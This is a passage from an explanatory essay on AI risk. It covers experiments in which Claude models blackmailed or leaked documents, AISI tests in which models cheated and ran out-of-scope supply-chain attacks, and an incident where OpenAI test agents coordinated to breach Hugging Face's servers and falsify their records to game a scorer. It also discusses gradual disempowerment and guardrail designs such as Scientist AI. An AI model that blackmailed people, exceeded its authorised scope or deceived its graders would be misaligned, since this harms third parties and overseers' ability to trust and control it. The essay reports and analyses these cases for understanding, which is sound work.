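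The model's goal also affected how often it did harm. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals that each conflicted with the company's plans. It leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A direct order not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced blackmail only from 96% to 37%.

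Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenarios repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, and they closed off the honest alternatives, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail somebody. They also acknowledge that they put the important facts conspicuously close together, so a model may have treated the affair as a clue it was supposed to use. At the time, they knew of no such blackmail in real use. The comparison between the columns is more reliable than any single figure, because the control condition was artificial in many of the same ways.

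One result suggests that a more realistic test might produce more blackmail. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. However, a model's written conclusion about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

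Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so newer models may have seen them in training, which makes those models hard to judge by the same scenarios. Newer models still break rules in other tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five models cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. They cheated without any threat of being replaced, on difficult tasks where a shortcut was available.

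### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. As a result, many agents had an impossible task, though nobody intended this.

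OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some gained access to its servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol for the rest.

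The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face's servers to look for information about how the program worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

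Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR found that understanding the scoring seemed to be the more important motive. Either way, the agents were trying to get a good score.

None of this looks like hostility to humanity. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents aimed to falsify the records of what they had done, but in the cases METR saw, this was meant to deceive the scoring program, not people. Self-preservation does not explain much either, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

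Yet the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined in, mainly because they thought it would help the others. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted to know that agent's name so that people could honour it.

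The agents were very good at breaking into computers, but they were not superhuman at everything. Some crashed their own machines. They duplicated work and got into conflicts over shared tools. They had not found a general way to fool the scoring program by the end of the period METR studied, and they never discovered that they didn't need to.

METR's account of the motive is probably the best available, but it has weaknesses. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also decided which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

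As in Anthropic's experiment, the situation gave the agents a reason to misbehave. But this time OpenAI had helped create the opportunity by reducing the safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. Capability mattered too, because an agent that could not break into Hugging Face would have had to give up or fail its task, however strong its incentive to score well.

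The incident partly undercuts the hope that early failures will teach developers to control later systems. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The attack happened despite the kind of warning that optimists expect. Afterwards, OpenAI did pause some training and tighten its controls, which gives the optimists some support.

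### What Astra and Sol can show

Anthropic kept the model the same and changed its situation. AISI accidentally did the reverse when it set several models the same cybersecurity challenge, with access to the internet, for a total of 122 runs. It later discovered that in ten runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Models evidently differ in how likely they are to do this when given the same opportunity, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

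In September 2026 AISI published a deliberate comparison of models, this time in a simulation. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

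Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

Astra is also the more capable model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it an average success rate of 59% on a set of long cybersecurity scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. It is tempting to conclude that greater capability made Astra more dangerous, and in one sense it may have. But a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it through:

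$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Astra nearly always succeeding and Sol succeeding about one time in five, the results would have been close to what AISI found, even though the models were equally willing to attack. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Astra completed attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol, while its success rate in Irregular's scenarios was only about 2.2 times as high. If the 2.2 ratio held in AISI's simulation, which nobody has shown, Astra must have made about twice as many attempts.

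Even a difference in attempts would not show that capability caused it, because OpenAI trained the two models differently, and any of those training differences could affect how readily a model goes beyond its instructions. Adding GPT-5.5 gives a series of three that rises with each new model, which is slightly stronger evidence. But cheating did not rise with each new model in AISI's tests, where GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%.

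In OpenAI's own tests, however, the more capable model, Astra, behaved better than Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's conduct and 73 about Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in every setting.

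The two sets of results could both be right. Most tasks give a model little to gain by breaking the rules, and on those Astra may well be the more obedient of the two models. A hacking test with the filters off and tempting targets in reach is very different. Astra may also have realised that AISI's world was simulated and behaved differently because of it. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, but thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

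A better test of capability would vary only how much a single model could do, for example by giving it more time or better tools, while keeping its goals and situation the same. Comparing two models that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of capability.

The evidence is stronger on how capability affects the outcome once a model attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test on a simulated company network with much better defences. AISI told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability, not their willingness. Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed, typically after about 43 hours and at a cost of $429. The network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, so a well-guarded company might have stopped Astra. But if both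 models had gone beyond their instructions equally often and attacked this network, only Astra would have got in.

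## Gradual disempowerment: losing control to AI that is not hostile

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted against their developers' wishes, but people might also lose control of their societies while every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a substantial risk of this even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever tries to seize power. Hans Moravec also expected people to become unnecessary and recommended that they bow out, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome an existential catastrophe.

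The gradual disempowerment argument comes closer than any other to deriving danger from superhuman ability alone. It would hold even if machines had no goals, whereas a paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of the goal it pursues.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems depend on human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen these systems run without human labor and thought.

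A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money. She has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the woman's job for less, she loses her pay, and the coffee business no longer has a reason to serve her.

Earlier machines also took people's jobs, but people could move into other work. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate and why, but AI may eventually do that part too.

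States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing troops. They point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can take less notice of their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position. If machines also replaced its police and army, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

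The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how much harm an idea can do. A sect that tells its members to starve themselves soon dies out, but AI systems could go on spreading its teaching after all the members had died.

### Why the three might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a bad economy can damage a healthy state as easily as the state can correct the economy, and that the same is true of a state and its culture. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI will have similar reasons to lobby and advertise, and more money to do it with.

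People could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. Suppose one insurance company has people review every claim, while its rival lets an AI system decide in seconds at a tenth of the cost. Customers move to the cheaper company, and the first has to copy it or close, even if its manager regrets it. Governments face the same pressure over their armies and economies, because a country that keeps people in charge of everything may fall behind one that doesn't. Students also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer people will be able to do it.

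Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who remain marginal in the states around them even though their art is in some ways flourishing with the help of modern tools. In a more extreme outcome, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

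### Two dollars an hour

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing.

Suppose a bookkeeper earns 30 dollars an hour, and computing that costs 2 dollars can do an hour of her work. Her employer will not pay the difference for long, so her pay cannot stay above 2 dollars. It also won't fall to nothing, since each hour she works still saves 2 dollars' worth of computing. In Restrepo's model, the most she can earn per hour in the long run is

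$$W = A \times c$$

Here $c$ is the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of her work, and $A$ is the value of each unit of computing. If other uses made computing so valuable that replacing her for an hour cost 50 dollars, she could earn up to 50 dollars an hour.

Restrepo expects computers to take over all the work that economic growth depends on, such as producing energy and running supply chains. People might keep some of the remaining work, such as hospitality and live performance. But the same limit applies to their pay, because employers would automate that work too if people charged more than the computing would cost.

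More hopefully, he also proves that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group earn at least as much in real terms as they did before. Otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and be better off. So if everyone's pay fell from 30 dollars to 2, prices would have to fall to a fifteenth of their old level or lower. This result applies only to workers' total earnings, so a bookkeeper who had spent years learning a scarce skill could still lose a great deal.

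The proof does not work if land or energy is also scarce. The people in the zone would need fields, and the owner of a data centre might outbid them for the land. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. This is less reassuring for tenants, who would have to pay those rents. Whether AI makes people poor, as in the extreme version of gradual disempowerment, may therefore depend largely on who owns things AI can't make more of.

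Even if nobody becomes poorer, people's share of the economy shrinks. If people contribute $H$ units of output and computing contributes $Q$, people's share is

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

If people produce 100 units and AI produces 900, people's share of total output is 10%. If AI's output then grows to 9,900 units, people's share falls to 1%, although they produce as much as before.

If half of them went on strike, the economy would lose 5% of its output in the first case, which would alarm any government, but only half of one percent in the second. Restrepo remarks that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

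### Income without work

People could have income beyond what they earn from work. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. In the example, a public that owned a tenth of the computing would receive 990 of AI's 9,900 units on top of the 100 it produced itself. Its income would be nearly 11% of the total, although its work contributed only 1%.

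Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning property is enough to keep people in power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, many of those aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and most people would be content to lose power if it left them that well off.

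Their objection to state payments is more worrying. A government that relies on taxes from workers loses revenue if it ruins them, but one that taxes AI and pays everyone an allowance saves money whenever it cuts the allowance. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people dependent on a state that had less need of them.

Voters could throw out a government that cut the allowance. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s, and it has remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so the example is most encouraging for countries that settle who will own and tax AI before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that elections could continue without meaning much. If ministers relied on AI to draft laws and citizens relied on it to explain them, people could still vote but might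 have little idea what they were voting for.

Some work may also keep its value because a person does it. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet spectators still prefer to watch people. Restrepo assumes that enough computing could make up for any missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the world's best therapists and was available at any hour. Plenty of people probably wouldn't. But parents at a school concert want to hear their own children rather than better musicians, and no amount of computing will change that. If buyers always spent 5% of their income on things they wanted from a person, human work would remain 5% of the economy however much AI produced.

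This would be an exception to Restrepo's result. It might give millions of people a decent living, though not necessarily much influence. Kings valued their court musicians and paid some of them well, but seldom consulted them about government.

### Does capability become power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question an earlier step in the argument, that more capable AI will control more. dkalish's blog post *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay that contrasts two views of how people might lose control. On one view, a more capable system becomes more powerful more or less automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think it becomes powerful only if people and institutions let it.

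The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. It also predicts that adoption will be slow. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

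Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They also think machines gain power because people hand it over, but they expect competition to leave people little choice, as with the insurance company. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of medicine is a useful reply. Many doctors use AI to write up their notes, and some ask it for a second opinion, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it make the diagnosis. These rules bind every doctor in the country, so a careful doctor does not lose out to a reckless one. A law could protect the careful insurance company in the same way. No comparable authority governs countries, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say such limits need international coordination.

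Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also make an exception for misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI. That exception doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which happens through organisations adopting AI.

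The process might also interrupt itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is quite a strong assumption, because people who have lost their income buy less, which could leave AI companies short of customers, and they may vote for anyone who promises to shut the data centres.

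### Would wages give a warning?

Pay may not provide an early warning, even if the argument is right and people lose their place in the economy before they lose much else. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better programs, pay can jump up or down each time a program succeeds.

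In the second case, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium for a while. The bookkeeper might get a rise every year until a program could do the last of her tasks, and then her pay would drop at once to the cost of running the program. Good wages are therefore weak evidence that people are keeping their role in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues would also track what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

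### Whether institutions will adapt

If AI comes to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, institutions would lose one of their reasons for serving us. That would leave us powerless only if nothing replaced that reason, so the argument also depends on the premise that institutions will not adapt.

Institutions sometimes serve people whose work they don't need. Most rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on pensions for people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, only the first reason would remain, and only as long as votes still counted.

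Kulveit and colleagues think the premise is uncertain and that people can still intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenues, and developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of other machines. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by getting round it. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

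Some developers now take the possibility seriously. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a statement posted on 22 November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*; statement also reported in ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). He wants technology that gives all humans more agency, and thinks this will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

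The one change of course Wang mentioned was a call by Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, for all AI companies to devote most of their computing to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself. That shift might make a sudden loss of control less likely. But the insurance company that replaced its reviewers was a customer, and more computing would help customers replace people sooner.

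## Scientist AI and maternal care: two designs for safe superhuman AI

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible, hope to make machines safe through their design. Bengio wants to build a machine with no goals, which would have no reason to act against us. Hinton wants to give machines an extra motive, something like a mother's care for her child. Both expect trouble if companies carry on as they are, but they think a machine could be far more capable than we are without harming us.

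### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call Bengio's design Scientist AI. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be highly intelligent but have almost no way to affect the world. Scientist AI would be as intelligent as its makers could manage, with no goals of its own and very few affordances.

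One part of it, the world model, would propose theories to explain the evidence. Another part would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities. These should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely turn out to be true. A doctor could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver and get a figure with reasons that she could question further, and the system would have no goal that depended on what she did with the answer.

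Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training could produce such a system. Suppose people claim on thousands of web pages that goldfish have a three-second memory. A language model learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI's training data would record only that these people made the claim, and the system would have to explain why they made it. The claim might be true, or people might have been repeating a myth. Experiments in which goldfish remember for months how to get food would support the second explanation. Similarly, the system could learn from novels that people facing death usually resist, without learning to resist anything itself.

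Bengio and his colleagues also want training to ignore the effects of the system's answers, a property they call consequence invariance. Today's chatbots are rewarded when people approve of their answers, so praising a bad poem can earn a reward. Scientist AI's training would not reward flattery, because it would only measure how well the system explained a fixed body of evidence.

Some predictions change what they predict. If a trusted system publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction that the bank is safe may also come true. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let separate software choose between the answers, using rules that people have written and checked. They had earlier suggested asking what would happen if the system did not exist.

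### Judging another system's actions

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the consequences before the patch was installed, with independent checks as a backup.

Let $h_1$ be the predicted probability of some specified harm if the action goes ahead, and $h_0$ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

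$$\Delta = \ln\frac{h_1}{1-h_1} - \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}$$

It blocks the action if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold that people chose. If installing the patch would raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.5%, $\Delta$ is about 1.6, so a threshold of 1 would block the installation.

Small risks can add up. A hundred actions that each contributed 0.05 would all pass, but together would raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and his colleagues set a separate limit on the whole series of actions, but they have to assume that an honest predictor would stay within it. They also assume that doing nothing is safe. It often is, but a patient may die if a paramedic asks for the dose of an antidote and gets no answer.

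In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. A superhuman agent would therefore need a superhuman predictor as its guardrail, and that predictor would have to be trustworthy before it could be relied on.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability does not require a single superhuman agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a chip or checking somebody else's design. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services, though none would need goals beyond its own task. Bengio, by contrast, would build a single system with a great deal of understanding and no goals.

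### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, in June 2025 with about $30 million. The governments of Canada and Germany have since given it C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

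So far the main result is a theorem. Imagine all the untrained predictors that engineers might start from, sorted by how badly they fit the evidence. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of fit, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes getting a dangerous one at most a thousand times more likely, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

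They expect $R$ to be tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated errors. To help someone release a virus, a predictor might have to rate every step as safe, from ordering the materials to transporting the virus, while staying accurate about nearly everything else. Random errors would rarely form that pattern. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards the pattern.

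The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on the two numbers, which nobody has measured. Belrose and Pope objected that people who predict hostile AI by counting bad goals ignore which networks training favours, and the same objection applies to people who predict safe AI by counting dangerous predictors. Bengio and his colleagues include $C$ to allow for this, but they have only argued that $C$ is small and have not yet confirmed it empirically.

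The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and his colleagues list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theorem's assumptions.

None of the papers on LawZero's list reports a trained Scientist AI, though one describes an experiment on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. Engineers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell when it is being trained.

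Bengio is nevertheless very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, that LawZero had turned to shorter-term work. It now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid producing systems that cheat and hide their cheating.

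Bengio compares present methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the road. The drivers slow down only at the detectors, and clever drivers may hack them. He would prefer a driver who believes that God is watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also expected to be watched. They thought the scoring program would check their methods, so they tried to find out how it worked. Bengio's driver can't do this to God, but an AI might do it to any detector people can build. The comparison also fits Scientist AI rather badly, because the driver still has a goal of his own, which Scientist AI is designed not to have.

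### Whether a predictor would remain one

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent. A man who wanted to ruin a rival's business could ask which action would most damage it, take that action, report the result and ask again. Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but together they would pursue his goal with superhuman skill. If he replaced himself with a simple program that did the same, the program and Scientist AI would together form an artificial agent.

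Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves and want guardrails, security around the system and laws to prevent it. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio also denies that people need agents to benefit from AI, calling this a false choice. He says a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI killed billions of people.

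He may be right about what people need, but companies also sell things that people want and don't need. A firm that can buy an agent to run its warehouse will not be satisfied with forecasts about the warehouse, even excellent ones. LawZero is also working on agents that it could build on top of the predictor, but its safety case does not yet cover them. The predictor's best chance of competing may be as a guardrail, since a company could add one without giving up its agent.

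A system might also develop goals that nobody gave it. For example, one that learns to predict accurately might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would not improve its score, because the evidence it trains on is fixed. Their system would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long plot difficult. When it reasoned at length, it would have to state its reasons in ordinary language and give each a probability. A hidden motive should therefore either appear among the reasons or make the predictions worse. They admit that a system could have beliefs that no sentence expresses, and that they haven't fully solved the problem of uncovering them.

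Consequence invariance would be difficult for a business to maintain. It forbids developers from choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. But if customers preferred the version that predicted their plans would succeed, a company would be tempted to keep that one. If it did, it would be selecting predictors for their effects on people, even if the training program was faultless.

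Honesty also offers only limited protection. In 1958 an honest predictor might have given a low probability that thalidomide would harm unborn babies, because hardly anyone had looked for such harm. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the best estimate its evidence allows. This is nearly the opposite of the threat claim. But more computing power would not supply missing evidence, and both doctors and poisoners could use accurate answers about poisons. Bengio told CBS News that people could still use powerful AI against one another even if the alignment problem were solved.

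### Hinton's mother

Hinton proposed his design at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks we will fail to keep machines permanently subservient once they are cleverer than we are. He looked for cases in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one guide it, and the one he found was a mother with her baby. She gets up at three in the morning when the baby cries, although she could easily overpower it.

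Like Bostrom, Hinton expects capable agents to seek survival and control. A mother may seek both too, but partly for her child's sake, and she wouldn't take a pill that stopped her from loving the child. If Bostrom is right that agents tend to preserve their goals, a machine that cared about us would resist attempts to remove that care. But it would also resist correction if its care were slightly wrong. For example, a machine that valued only our safety might never let us climb a mountain.

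Hinton admitted that he did not know how engineers could give a machine such an instinct, and he urged researchers to work on it. In human mothers, evolution produced the instinct over millions of years, and hormones and daily contact with the baby help maintain it. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about maternal love, but they may learn only how to describe it.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh thinks the most intelligent people tend to be kind, and he hopes a very intelligent AI might be kind too, without any such engineering. Hinton doesn't count on this, and nobody can if the orthogonality thesis is true.

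The comparison also suggests less control than Hinton wants. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it can't stop her from moving to another city or having it vaccinated. Babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might remain the machine's children forever. Mothers also usually care most about their own children. A bear protecting her cubs is dangerous to hikers, and a machine devoted to the citizens of one country could be dangerous to everyone else.

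Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the image collection ImageNet, objected at the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. When the two shared a stage a year later, she insisted that "AI is a tool", as Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Andrew Ng, who once led Google Brain, complained there about the story that AI is becoming a separate species. Hinton pointed to recent systems that had escaped their test environments.

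Li raises a good objection to life under a loving machine. Few forty-year-olds would want their mother to choose their job, even if she chose better than they did. But the objection doesn't answer Hinton's worry that we may be unable to keep a superhuman agent as a tool. If Li is right that we should keep superhuman AI as a tool, Bengio's design is the more natural one to try.

Yann LeCun, who thinks machines have no inborn wish to dominate, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. Engineers would build the system so that it could act only to complete the tasks people gave it, within fixed guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compares the guardrails to animal instincts.

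LeCun would therefore keep the obedience that Hinton expects to fail and add the care that Hinton wants. The two could conflict, since a submissive machine would help a smoker buy cigarettes and an empathetic one might hide them. His engineers would also have to define how the system measures empathy, and if they got the definition slightly wrong, a superhuman machine would be very good at satisfying it without helping anyone.

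### The humans who served ants

An AI's devotion might not protect us even if engineers could produce it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer presents short memoirs by imagined people whose whole purpose is to serve ants. The people stand for a superintelligence and the ants for us.

In one memoir, people build bridges for their colonies and spear every anteater they see, with great satisfaction. Then a disease kills the colonies. The people had never studied disease, because the ants didn't know this was needed. In another, the people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to kill them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the people kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they had no concept of a farm.

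One memoir describes an approach like Scientist AI, in which people may study anything but may help the ants only by giving them information. The people manage to tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection, and a fungus kills the colonies. Conitzer concludes that such an AI might be far less helpful than it could be.

The comparison seems too pessimistic here. Most patients can't explain how an antibiotic works, but they can take it on a doctor's advice. We could follow a predictor's advice in the same way, and it could save us from diseases we didn't understand. But the more we did this, the less it would matter that the machine couldn't act for itself, since we would be acting on its behalf for reasons we couldn't check.

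A motherly machine would not have to wait for us to understand before it acted. In the last memoir, people try to work out what ants would want if ants knew what people know. A council argues for a long time, and its best guess leads engineers to send some ants through space at nearly the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The people are conscientious and mean well, but it is hard to say that they are doing what the ants want, because an ant that could have an opinion about space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

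Conitzer allows that the gap between future AI and us may be smaller than the gap between us and ants. With time and help, we might then be able to follow the AI's reasons and object to them. We also have language, so we can ask the machine what it is planning and tell it to stop. A baby can do none of this, so Hinton's comparison of AI and humans to a mother and baby is closer to the ant comparison.

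### What success would prove

The claim that superhuman machines must threaten people covers every such machine, so a single safe one would refute it. If LawZero built a predictor that had no goals and understood almost everything better than people do, it would show that a machine with superhuman understanding need not itself be dangerous. It would also count against the idea that general intelligence requires human feelings. We would learn little from it about agents, which are what most companies are building.

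A caring machine that still treated us well when it no longer needed us would refute the claim that superhuman machines must threaten people in the harder case, where the machine can act freely. It would show that a human-like motive can make a superhuman machine safe, but not that a machine needs such a motive to be superhuman. However, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety until it had the power to harm us, as with Bostrom's machine that cares only about the digits of pi.

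Superhuman predictors already exist in narrow fields. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by hand, and it has shown no sign of having goals. But it can't answer questions about banks or viruses, and it doesn't have to model people who lie. The case for a general predictor is so far only mathematical.

The evidence for Hinton's design comes almost entirely from mothers. The nearest thing to a test in a machine may be Anthropic's blueprint experiment, in which Claude Opus 4 almost never leaked the documents when its goal was to put ethical principles first. But the researchers had written that goal only into the model's instructions, where the next user could delete it.
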